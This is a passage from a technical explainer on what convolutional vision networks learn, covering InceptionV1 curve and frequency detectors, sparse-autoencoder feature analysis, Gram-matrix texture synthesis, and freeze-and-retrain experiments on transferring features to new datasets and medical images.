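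| 3 (conv2d2) | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, first textures |
| 4 (mixed3a) | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, changes from fine to coarse detail, absence of colour |
| 5 (mixed3b) | 480 | object boundaries, longer curves, spirals, fur, eyes, very small heads |

InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of most networks, perhaps because training barely changed them. The network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

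Some later detectors are easy to understand from their weights. A "black and white" unit in the fourth layer has large negative weights from colour detectors and almost no large positive weights, so any colour suppresses it. Nothing would suppress it in images from a monochrome camera. Other detectors reflect the training photographs. ImageNet contains many dogs, and the fifth layer has units that detect fur parting in a particular direction.

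The researchers who defined these families described them as ad hoc. They suspected that some are real groupings and used others only for convenience. They studied some units for only a few minutes, and many units in the fifth layer did not fit any family.

### From opposite filters to lines and curves

A Gabor filter at phase zero responds to an edge only at some positions and only for one polarity (one order of dark and bright). In InceptionV1 and other vision networks, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. A "complex Gabor" unit in the second layer adds the two.

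The smallest filter of this kind is a single row with the weights −1, 2, −1. The table shows its responses, after a rectifier and with no bias, to the six-pixel row from the Sobel example (50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150) and to the same row reversed:

| | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 | column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark to bright, filter (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| dark to bright, filter (1, −2, 1) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
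| dark to bright, sum | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| bright to dark, filter (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| bright to dark, filter (1, −2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| bright to dark, sum | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The two sums are identical, so the new unit responds to the edge whichever side is bright. It also responds at two neighbouring positions, while each filter alone responds at only one. Without the rectifier, the two responses would cancel everywhere. Real complex Gabor units also combine filters of slightly different orientations, and perpendicular filters inhibit them. These units resemble the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described.

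The second layer's 1 × 1 filters can only combine responses at the same position. The third layer's 3 × 3 filters can also combine responses from neighboring positions, so they can detect spatial arrangements of edges. Suppose there are three feature maps, for vertical edges, edges leaning 30 degrees left and edges leaning 30 degrees right. Each map has a response of 100 to an edge at its own angle, 40 to an edge 30 degrees off and 0 to an edge 60 degrees off.

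A line unit has a weight of 1 at three positions on the vertical map, one above the other, and a bias of −200. A straight vertical line gives 300 − 200 = 100. An edge that covers only one position gives 100 − 200 = −100, which the rectifier turns into 0.

A curve unit with the same bias adds values from the left-leaning map at the top, the vertical map in the middle and the right-leaning map at the bottom. An arc shaped like a closing bracket gives 300 − 200 = 100. A straight line gives 40 + 100 + 40 − 200 = −20, and an opening bracket gives 100 − 200 = −100. The unit outputs 0 for both.

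Real units are less strict and respond moderately to incomplete shapes. InceptionV1 also builds its curve detectors over several layers. Detectors for short lines feed detectors for longer lines and small curves, which feed detectors for larger curves, always through positive weights along the tangent of the shape. Curve units in the third and fourth layers still respond weakly to the opposite curve, but those in the fifth layer do not.

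The fifth layer has ten clear curve detectors. As a curve rotates, one detector's response fades and the next one's rises, while colour and brightness make little difference. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of these detectors had responded to them. The strongest responses reliably came from curves, but the detector responded to only 11% of image patches, and usually weakly. When responses are weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. In tests with drawn stimuli, a barely visible change in a curve's angle or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations, a weakness shared by Gabor units in the second layer.

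Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account of curve detection in *Curve Circuits* by writing the weights by hand. One of them used a short program to fill in about 50,000 weights over five layers, following the steps from Gabor filters to lines to curves without consulting the learned values. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial units approximated the learned ones, which would be very unlikely if the account were badly wrong. However, the artificial units were not robust to colour and texture. The learned circuit also takes input from colour and texture units in its intermediate layers, so the account better explains how the network finds a clean curve than how it finds one in a cluttered photograph.

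Joining separate fragments into one long contour is harder, and many neuroscientists assumed it requires recurrence, meaning signals that travel back or sideways as well as forward. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) showed in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* that AlexNet, whose signals only travel forward, can in principle do it in a human-like way. Doshi cautions in the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* that recurrence may still matter.

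### High-low frequency detectors and object boundaries

Curve detectors were unsurprising because neuroscientists had already found them in animals. Fifteen units in the fourth layer, which were less expected, respond to a region of fine detail beside a smooth one. Schubert and colleagues call them high-low frequency detectors. The photographs that activate them typically show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. Tests using drawn patterns with a different frequency on each side confirmed that each unit responds to a limited range of orientations and that together the units cover all 360 degrees.

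The weights explain how this works. The strongest inputs from the third layer fall into two groups, one that responds to fine texture in general and one that responds to smooth areas. A high-low frequency detector places them on opposite sides. In simplified form, with h for the fine-texture response and s for the smooth response on the left (L) or right (R), a detector for "fine on the left" computes

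max(0, h_L − h_R + s_R − s_L)

If fine texture gives h = 100 and s = 0, and a smooth area gives h = 0 and s = 100, then texture on the left and a smooth area on the right produce 200. Texture on both sides produces 0, as does a smooth area on the left with texture on the right.

To check that the two groups were more than an impression, Schubert and colleagues split the weights mathematically, with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the weight from input channel c at position p as

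W(p, c) ≈ S₁(p)C₁(c) + S₂(p)C₂(c)

where C₁ and C₂ may contain no negative numbers. One of the resulting mixtures of channels responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. The position patterns S₁ and S₂ were close to mirror opposites. InceptionV1 squeezes its channels through a narrow step between these two layers, which may make the split look cleaner than it otherwise would, but similar factors turned up in networks without that step.

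In the fifth layer, high-low frequency detectors mainly help units detect boundaries between objects. One unit for vertical boundaries has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, so it responds whichever side is smooth. It also takes input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line endings. Eight of the 20 fifth-layer units most strongly connected to the high-low family detect some kind of boundary. Negative weights from this family let a unit respond only where a surface continues unbroken.

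The detectors also respond to changes in frequency that don't mark an object's boundary, such as the text of a watermark, or brushed metal beside a shiny screen on the same music player. The cue depends partly on the camera. A lens that keeps the whole scene in focus would weaken it, so the boundary units would have to rely more on edges and colour.

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found three candidates in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. This is good evidence that the detectors recur across networks, though it comes from only a handful of them.

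### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units respond to several unrelated features, so a label such as "curve detector" can be incomplete. Olah and colleagues show a unit in a later layer that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. If such units are common, a list of labelled units is a poor description of the network.

A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose fur alone produces the responses (1, 0) in two units, a curve produces (0, 1) and a colour border produces (0.7, 0.7). Testing only the first unit would show that it responds to both fur and colour borders. The two responses together still distinguish all three features, as long as the features seldom occur at the same place.

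Sparse autoencoders try to recover the features. They approximate the responses x of all units at one position as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, meaning a combination of units, and only a few of the coefficients fᵢ differ from zero. Olshausen and Field used the same kind of sum for pixels. Here a small network computes the coefficients directly from x.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. One unit in the second layer, which could not be classified in the survey, split into brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. A unit in the fifth layer that Schubert and colleagues list as a boundary detector split into a general boundary feature and another for boundaries with fur. Gorton also found new curve features at orientations that the ten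 known detectors did not cover.

The fifth layer also contains units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. One of these units split mostly into two ordinary curve features, but a third feature still responded to both curves. When Gorton raised the penalty on active features, that third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, so the features found depend partly on a setting the experimenter chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it gives examples but doesn't count how many units split cleanly.

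In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, a later paper also from 2024, Gorton looked for families automatically by training a related model on the fifth layer's responses to 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images). The features clustered into families much like those the survey had defined by hand. The model also recovered the features' symmetries, which had not been specified in advance. A line feature repeated after a rotation of 180 degrees, and a curve feature repeated only after 360.

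*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examines the next five layers, each of which has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In one of these layers, features for animal parts drew roughly 40 to 60% of their weight from the 5 × 5 branch, so they lean towards that branch but also draw on the others. Such autoencoders tend to accumulate features that never become active. To limit this, Bozoukov kept exactly the 32 strongest features at each position and used the same weights for encoding and decoding. This work also relies mainly on selected examples.

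### Texture as a Gram matrix

The Gram matrix describes a texture without recording where its parts lie. If F(i, m) is the response of feature map i at position m, its entries are

G(i, j) = Σₘ F(i, m) · F(j, m)

An entry on the diagonal measures how strongly one map responds over the whole image. An entry off the diagonal measures how far two maps respond in the same places. Take a vertical-edge map and a horizontal-edge map with four positions each:

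| image | vertical edges | horizontal edges | G(1,1) | G(1,2) | G(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate strokes | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| B: crossing strokes | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C: the crossings of B, moved | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

A and B contain the same amount of each edge, but the edges cross in B, as in woven cloth, but not in A, so the value of G(1,2) differs between them. B and C have the same matrix even though their edges cross in different places.

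Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used these matrices to generate new textures. They passed a photograph of a texture through VGG-19, a CNN trained to recognise objects, and computed Gram matrices in several layers. Then they started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its matrices matched. A common form of the loss is

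L = Σₗ ‖Ĝₗ − Gₗ‖² / (4 Mₗ Nₗ²)

where Nₗ is the number of feature maps in layer l, Mₗ is the number of positions in each, and Ĝₗ belongs to the new image. In the example, N = 2 and M = 4. A and B differ by 4 in both off-diagonal entries, so the loss between them is (16 + 16)/64 = 0.5. Between B and C it is 0.

The result has the stones or threads of the original in new positions. Units in later layers respond to larger patches, so also matching their matrices preserves larger arrangements, such as the shape of a whole stone.

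### How human the texture features are

Synthetic textures of this kind can look convincing, but CNNs group textures only partly as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "scaly" and "woven". They computed Gram matrices in five layers of each of 12 CNNs, used an algorithm to sort the images into 47 clusters and measured how much information an image's cluster gave about its human class. The best result was about 2.7 bits, compared with about 5.5 bits (log₂ 47) for a perfect match.

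Agreement with the human classes generally rose with depth, so the earliest of the five layers usually did worst. The algorithm received no labels, however, and a trained classifier might extract more from the same matrices. The study also compared the networks' results with Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition, and found no significant correlation. With 12 networks, only a correlation of nearly 0.6 or more would have counted as significant, so a moderate link remains possible, although all seven correlations were slightly negative.

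In a second study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) showed 51 participants three grey textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. The textures, all from the class "braided", were of four kinds: real photographs, textures made with the method of Gatys and colleagues, simpler ones from an older algorithm, and very simple black-and-white patterns. People easily picked out the simplest patterns but often confused the other three kinds.

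For VGG-19 and three vision transformers, the researchers then measured whether images that are close neighbours in one set of responses are also neighbours in another. They used information imbalance, which is calculated by finding each image's nearest neighbour in one set, looking up that neighbour's rank in the other set, averaging these ranks and multiplying by 2/N, where N is the number of images. The result is close to 0 if the neighbours agree and close to 1 if they are unrelated. With 5,640 images, an average rank of 282 gives 0.1.

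In the transformers, the three richer kinds of texture had closely matching neighbours, and the pattern of matches correlated strongly with human confusions. In VGG-19, hardly any neighbours matched between kinds, and the correlation was not significant. De Paolis and colleagues think the architecture is probably the reason. Their evidence is thin, since they tested only one CNN and each correlation uses six pairs of texture kinds. They also averaged the transformers' responses over the whole image, which removes position. If the VGG-19 responses kept their positions, that alone would lower the measured similarity between rearranged textures.

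Given these two studies, it is risky for an engineer to assume that two road surfaces or tissue samples that look alike will produce similar responses in a CNN, though neither study shows that the network's texture features are useless.

### Low-level features in whole layers

The unit-by-unit evidence comes mostly from one old network. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) looked at whole layers of four newer networks, a ConvNeXt and three transformers. They measured edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness in 2,000 photographs. For each property, they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine categories. In an early layer of every network, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one category with it, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

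So early layers group images largely by simple visual properties, in both transformers and CNNs. Colour contributed a great deal to this, and the share might be lower for ordinary images, because two thirds of the categories consist of extremes. The share fell considerably in later layers of the two networks trained as classifiers, ConvNeXt and one of the transformers, but stayed high until late in the other two.

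The edges and textures in a photograph can come from the background as well as the subject. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) studied four CNN designs on five sets of plant and crop images. Earlier work had shown that such networks could often identify the class from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels that was mostly background. On one set with two classes, weeds and crops, the networks were right about 91% of the time.

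In the new study, Dalal and colleagues investigated what the units respond to in these patches. For each selected unit, an algorithm searched for a rule, such as a range of edge strengths, that separated the patches with strong responses from those with weak ones. The researchers then tested the rule on patches they had held back. They accepted it if responses were significantly higher where the rule applied and the difference was at least medium in size. Of 48,013 pairings of a unit with a feature type, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The pass rates were highest for edge statistics (64.5%), Gabor responses (60.9%) and Tamura features (48.5%), which measure the coarseness, contrast and direction of a texture.

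Several features of the study make the ranking less certain. Dalal and colleagues followed a language model's advice and tested edge and Gabor features only in the middle layers, where most types of feature did best. Tamura features, which they tested at all three depths, fell from 55.2% in the middle layers to 33.6% in the deepest. The study did not examine the earliest layers. The researchers also enlarged each tiny patch to the networks' full input size, which makes its edges much broader and softer than those in a normal photograph.

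The rates also did not follow the networks' reliance on background. Cassava images, where that reliance was high, had the lowest rate at 19.2%, and sugarcane images, where it was moderate, had the highest at 40.5%. Dalal and colleagues stress that these are associations. A unit may respond to soil texture without affecting the network's answer. Testing for an effect would require changing the soil in the image and running the network again.

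## Testing whether learned features can be reused on a new dataset

Knowing what a unit detects does not tell an engineer whether the unit will help with another task. Finding out takes an experiment.

### The freeze-and-retrain protocol

Call the old dataset A and the new one B. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train one network on A, or take a finished one. Train a second network of the same design wholly on B. Its accuracy on B is the baseline.
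2. Copy the first n layers of the A network into a new network and freeze them, so that further training cannot change them. If these layers store normalisation statistics, freeze those too.
3. Give the remaining layers random weights and train them on B. This is the transfer network.
4. Build a control in the same way, but copy its first n layers from the B network.
5. Compare all three networks on images from B that none of them trained on, and repeat for other values of n.

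Suppose the baseline reaches 80%, the transfer network 70% and the control 74%. The transfer network's lower accuracy does not by itself show that the layers from A are too specialised for B, because the control also falls short, and its frozen layers came from B. Those layers are good enough for 80%, since the B network reached that figure with them. The control did worse because its new upper layers, which started from random weights, did not find as good a solution as the old upper layers had found while training alongside the lower ones.

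In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this procedure and called the problem fragile co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, and retraining only one side may not restore the fit. The control divides the total loss into two parts:

baseline − transfer = (baseline − control) + (control − transfer)

In the example, broken co-adaptation accounts for 6 of the 10 points and specialisation to A for the other 4. Without the control, an engineer might blame the features for a training problem and discard layers that only needed fine-tuning (training the copied layers along with the new ones).

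### ImageNet split in two

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, with about 645,000 images each. They tested four such splits using an eight-layer network very similar to AlexNet. The baseline networks classified 62.5% of the validation images correctly. The same design reached 57.5% on all 1,000 classes, but there were twice as many classes to choose from.

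| frozen layers | control (layers from the same data) | transfer (layers from the other half) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1–2 | equal to the baseline | almost no loss |
| up to 3 | some loss | slight loss |
| up to 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss, mostly from broken co-adaptation |
| up to 6 or 7 | nearly back to the baseline | clear loss, mostly from specialisation |

The control recovers near the top of the network because relearning only one or two layers is easier. With seven layers frozen, the transfer networks were about 8 points below the baseline.

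Fine-tuning removed these losses. The controls returned to the baseline, and the transfer networks rose above it by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from the other half. Extra training time does not explain the gain, because the fine-tuned controls had also trained for twice as long in total, and the transfer networks still scored 1.4 points higher on average. The gain probably comes from something learned on the other half of ImageNet that remained after retraining.

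A second split divided ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural ones, to make the two halves as different as possible. Yosinski and colleagues placed 68 doubtful classes by hand, counting pizza as man-made and volcanoes as natural. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 in the random split. They did not plot a same-data control for this split, but broken co-adaptation should reduce accuracy about as much here as in the random split, so most of the additional 17-point drop probably comes from specialisation.

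Yosinski and colleagues also tested layers frozen at their random initial weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two such layers and was close to chance with three or more, so features from a distant task were still far better than random ones. This comparison may understate how well random weights can work, because the network with three random layers failed to converge and the researchers suspected that other settings would have helped. Earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues, with a smaller network and dataset, had found random filters almost as good as learned ones.

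Each network took 9.5 days to train, so there are few runs for any one layer. Both halves of the data always came from ImageNet, which is a more serious limit for anyone planning to reuse features elsewhere. The halves contained different objects, but all the images were ordinary photographs, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new type of sensor or to medical scans.

### The master key hypothesis

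In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues dispute the idea that filters become specialised in deeper layers. They propose that depthwise filters tend towards a common set that suits all visual data. Lindeberg and colleagues built on this proposal by running ConvNeXt with eight filter shapes.

To test it, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made/natural experiment in ConvNeXt Tiny. They copied the depthwise filters from the man-made network, froze them and trained all the other weights on the natural classes:

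| depthwise filters in the network for natural classes | accuracy |
|---|---|
| its own, trained normally | 86.9% |
| all copied from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| copied, then shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| copied from the first three layers only and repeated throughout | 86.9% |

Babaiee and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, a CNN with ordinary convolutions. It kept 92.5% of its baseline accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers frozen. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, with results close to those of the 2014 network. All ResNets have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it, so the shortcuts alone cannot explain why ResNet-50 did so well. They argue that if specialisation were inherent in CNNs, it would be strongest in the deepest and most accurate networks, but they found the reverse.

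For transfer between more varied datasets, they used a very small ConvNeXt and froze all its depthwise filters. These are the results for two targets, photographs of food and photographs of cat and dog breeds:

| source of the frozen filters | training images in the source | accuracy on food | accuracy on pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 87.6% | 56.0% |
| Food-101 | 75,000 | 87.3% | 61.9% |
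| hand-drawn sketches | 50,000 | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| STL-10 (animals and objects) | 5,000 | 81.8% | 60.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 4,000 | 78.2% | 52.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,000 | 79.1% | 45.2% |

Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, even when the subject was quite different. One exception was that filters learned from sketches helped with pets far more than filters learned from ImageNet did. The food network scored 9 points lower with filters from the pets network than with its own, so not every trained network learns equally general filters.

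In the pets column, some of the benefit from other datasets may come from easier training. Trained normally on the 4,000 pet photographs, the network reached only 36.3%. A second round of training on the same photographs, with its own filters frozen from the start, raised this to 52.4%. The network gained 16 points without any new images, so its first round of training was far from the best possible.

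### Does this overturn the 2014 result?

In the ConvNeXt experiments, the network learned its channel-mixing weights afresh on the new data, whereas Yosinski and colleagues had frozen all the weights in the copied layers, including those that mix channels. A ConvNeXt block with C channels has 49C depthwise weights and 8C² mixing weights. In the widest blocks of ConvNeXt Tiny, where C is 768, there are 37,632 depthwise weights and 4,718,592 mixing weights, so freezing the depthwise filters fixes less than 1% of the block's weights. A detector for a dog's head depends mainly on which simpler features it combines, and the network in the ConvNeXt experiments could relearn those combinations.

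Babaiee and colleagues also tried the opposite, freezing the mixing weights and training the rest. Accuracy fell sharply even in the same-data control, from 87.6% to 63.6% on food, from 66.6% to 47.7% on sketches and from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. On pets, where normal training had done badly, it rose from 36.3% to 43.6%. Since the frozen weights came from the same data, the losses indicate a training problem, probably broken co-adaptation. Babaiee and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether the mixing weights are specialised.

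As Cazenavette and colleagues found, even random spatial filters do fairly well when the mixing can train. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze them at their random starting values. On ImageNet, this cost 3.2 to 8.2 points in networks that follow each spatial convolution with a 1 × 1 mixing step, such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet. In ResNet-18, which has no such step in its blocks, it cost 35.3 points. The reason is that filtering an input x with several filters and then taking a weighted sum gives the same result as filtering once with the weighted sum of the filters:

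Σⱼ vⱼ (wⱼ ∗ x) = (Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼ) ∗ x

For example, a layer may contain the one-row filters (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−1, 0, 1), the middle row of an edge filter. A mixing step that learns the weights 1 and −1 creates an edge detector without changing either filter, because mixing the filters' outputs is equivalent to applying the subtracted filter directly. In real networks, rectifiers and normalisation between the filtering and mixing steps disturb this equivalence, and with depthwise filters it holds only loosely.

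When Gavrikov and Keuper removed the intermediate operations and supplied 128 times as many random filters, a small ResNet with those filters frozen reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the normal network's 91.6%. So if a network with trainable mixing works with copied filters, that is weak evidence that the filters are good, unless the experiment also includes frozen random filters as a control. Random filters did lose several points on ImageNet, while copied filters lost none in ConvNeXt, but these results come from different experiments.

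The choice of filters still matters. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) reports that 16 fixed edge filters outperformed random ones in a network that learned only how to combine them. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) found that a network can benefit from the statistics of trained filters without copying the filters exactly. They measured which weights in trained depthwise filters tend to rise and fall together, then drew new random filters with the same covariance. These usually worked better than ordinary random filters, especially when frozen. The advantage grew with filter size; a 3 × 3 filter has little structure to transfer.

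ResNet-50 challenges the 2014 result more strongly than ConvNeXt does. Its 49 convolutional layers include the 1 × 1 mixing layers, so freezing them all leaves little more than the final classifier to train. With those layers frozen, the network still lost 7.5% of its accuracy, and the cause is uncertain without a same-data control. Broken co-adaptation reduced accuracy only slightly at the top of the 2014 network, so specialisation is the more likely cause here too.

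Babaiee and colleagues also argue against inferring specialisation from such curves. In ResNet-18, they reversed the test by freezing the last layers and training the earlier ones. Under the 2014 reasoning, their results would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised. A simpler explanation is that early layers can learn to produce features that the frozen later layers can use. This supports interpreting every freeze test more narrowly, as a measure of how well the trainable part of a network can work with the frozen part.

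The master key experiments therefore correct only part of the 2014 result. They show that ConvNeXt's spatial filters are general at every depth and that large modern CNNs lose less than AlexNet did, but not that the deep features built from those filters are general. They are also consistent with the finding that the first two layers transfer almost without loss.

### Reuse on medical images

Medical scans are a harder test than a second set of photographs. A diagnosis often depends on small variations in local texture, such as tiny red dots on the retina, and there may be no central object at all. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones, then trained all layers on photographs of the retina. They measured AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher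 score than a randomly chosen eye without the disease. For ResNet-50 the results were:

| retinal training images | random start | random start with ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | – | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| about 250,000 | 96.4% | – | 96.7% |

With plenty of images, the ImageNet weights made hardly any difference. On chest X-rays, they improved results for some conditions and worsened them for others. At 5,000 images, they mainly helped ResNet-50 because it was too large for so little data. A CNN about a third as large reached 93.6% from a random start and 93.9% with ImageNet weights.

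The middle column shows that not all of the benefit came from learned features. For each layer, Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights, which preserved their scale but destroyed every edge and colour filter. At 10,000 images, this initialization still produced 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained with the ImageNet weights.

Actual feature reuse seemed to occur mostly in the lowest two layers or stages. When Raghu and colleagues copied only part of the ImageNet network, the first layer gave the largest single increase in training speed. Gabor filters generated from a formula worked equally well in that layer, so this benefit did not depend on training with photographs. One of their smaller networks did not appear to learn Gabor filters when trained from scratch on retinal images, and it erased some of those it received from ImageNet. Edge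 filters that suit photographs may help a network start learning a medical task even if they are not the filters the task ultimately needs.

Even with only 5,000 retinal images, fine-tuning all of ResNet-50's layers worked better than using it as a fixed feature extractor. A small dataset is therefore not enough reason to freeze every copied layer.

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, give a further warning about weight scale. They had a small CNN memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and measured how much earlier training on something else shortened memorisation. Training on images of random coloured pixels, which contain no edges or objects, also helped, and for a while it saved more time than it took. The last layer's weights had grown to 14 times their original size. In a related experiment with real images, these weights grew in the same way,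 and restoring their original scale removed the last layer's entire contribution. The convolutional layers kept their contribution after rescaling, and part of it lay in the covariance of their weights. The experiments cover only one small network and the speed of memorisation, but they show that faster training does not prove that a network has reused edges or textures.

Several 2026 studies look for feature reuse in medical networks by comparing a layer's responses in two networks. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) reports high similarity in the low and middle layers and large changes near the top for CT scans, although the pattern varied with the method and the amount of data. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) reports much the same pattern for one of its designs on breast ultrasound images, but describes the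 similarity as supporting evidence of reuse, not direct proof. This caution is sensible because Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layer of a large network barely changes during training even when it starts from random weights.

*From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) directly tests whether the distance a block's weights move during retraining predicts how important the block is. The researchers put the old weights back into blocks of an image-generating model and found that it did not. Starting from a model trained on natural photographs also gave better brain scans than starting from one trained on other medical images, and random weights with matching statistics did not reproduce the benefit. This differs from the retinal result at 10,000 images, so the share of transfer that comes from scale evidently depends on the model and the task. The model is not a CNN classifier,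 which limits how far these results apply here.

Pretraining on medical images does not always work better for a medical task. Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, trained networks to sort 5,300 dental X-rays into four classes, such as healthy teeth and teeth with caries. They froze all of DenseNet121, a standard CNN, except the last block and the new classifier. The network reached a macro-F1 score of 0.979 with ImageNet weights and 0.937 with weights from chest X-rays. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and counts every class equally. The result supports choosing ImageNet over chest X-rays for this task, but it does not show how much either set of pretrained weights contributed, because the comparison has no network trained from scratch and no same-data control. The two networks also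 received their images in different formats, which could account for some of the gap.

### Learning from fractals and from one photograph

If early features are really general, a network should be able to learn useful ones from images that look nothing like the target. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, tested this with fractals. They defined each class by a few random rules of the form

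x′ = Ax + b

where x is a point in the image, A rotates, stretches or shears its position, and b shifts it. A program picks one of the rules at random, moves the point, draws a dot and repeats this many times. Slight changes to the rules give different images of the same class. The main dataset had 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and no person had to label anything.

After training ResNet-50 on these fractals, they froze increasing numbers of its five stages and trained the rest on ordinary photographs:

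| frozen stages | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.4% | 75.7% | 82.7% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 72.2% | 77.9% |
| 1–2 | 92.0% | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| 1–3 | 89.3% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| 1–4 | 82.7% | 56.2% | 55.0% |
| 1–5 | 49.4% | 24.7% | 21.2% |

Training from scratch gave 87.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than a network with three frozen stages of fractal features. On the 100 ImageNet classes, training from scratch gave 75.3%, and accuracy fell below that when more than two stages were frozen. There was no same-data control, so the table doesn't show whether freezing lowered accuracy because the features were too specialised or because it broke co-adaptation between layers.

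The first-layer filters learned from fractals looked clearly different from those that networks learn from photographs, so features can be reused successfully even when they don't resemble the filters learned from photographs. Pre-training on fractals was still less effective than pre-training on photographs. A larger fractal dataset with 10,000 classes led to 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, compared with 96.8% for ImageNet. On the full ImageNet task, it led to 71.5%, below the 76.1% from a random start, so pre-training can reduce accuracy when the new dataset is large.

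Researchers have since extended this approach beyond the original CNNs. *FDIF* (2026) uses formula-generated volumes to prepare networks to outline organs and other structures in 3D medical scans. *FDSML* (2026) replaces the separate fractal classes with a measure of how close two images' formulas are, to preserve the gradual changes between them.

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, went further and used a single photograph. They cut it into more than a million overlapping crops, then rotated, rescaled and recoloured them. AlexNet learned from these crops without labels, for instance by grouping similar ones. To test each layer, Asano and colleagues froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its responses to ImageNet photographs:

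| source of the layer's weights | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| one photograph, no labels | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| 1.28 million photographs, no labels | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| 1.28 million photographs, with labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

One photograph was enough to train the first layer, but by the fifth layer the network trained on it was almost 30 points behind the one trained with labels. Training on altered crops was essential. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a network trained on unaltered copies of one image did hardly better than a random network, and rescaling was the most useful single alteration.

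Asano and colleagues conclude that one image can teach the first few layers as well as millions can, but in their freezing test, features from one photograph were not a full substitute for normally trained ones. With the first two layers frozen and the others retrained on ImageNet, the best single-photograph network reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for normal training and 42.6% for random frozen layers. The gap to normal training closed when the copied layers could train too, so the single-photograph features were still a good starting point.

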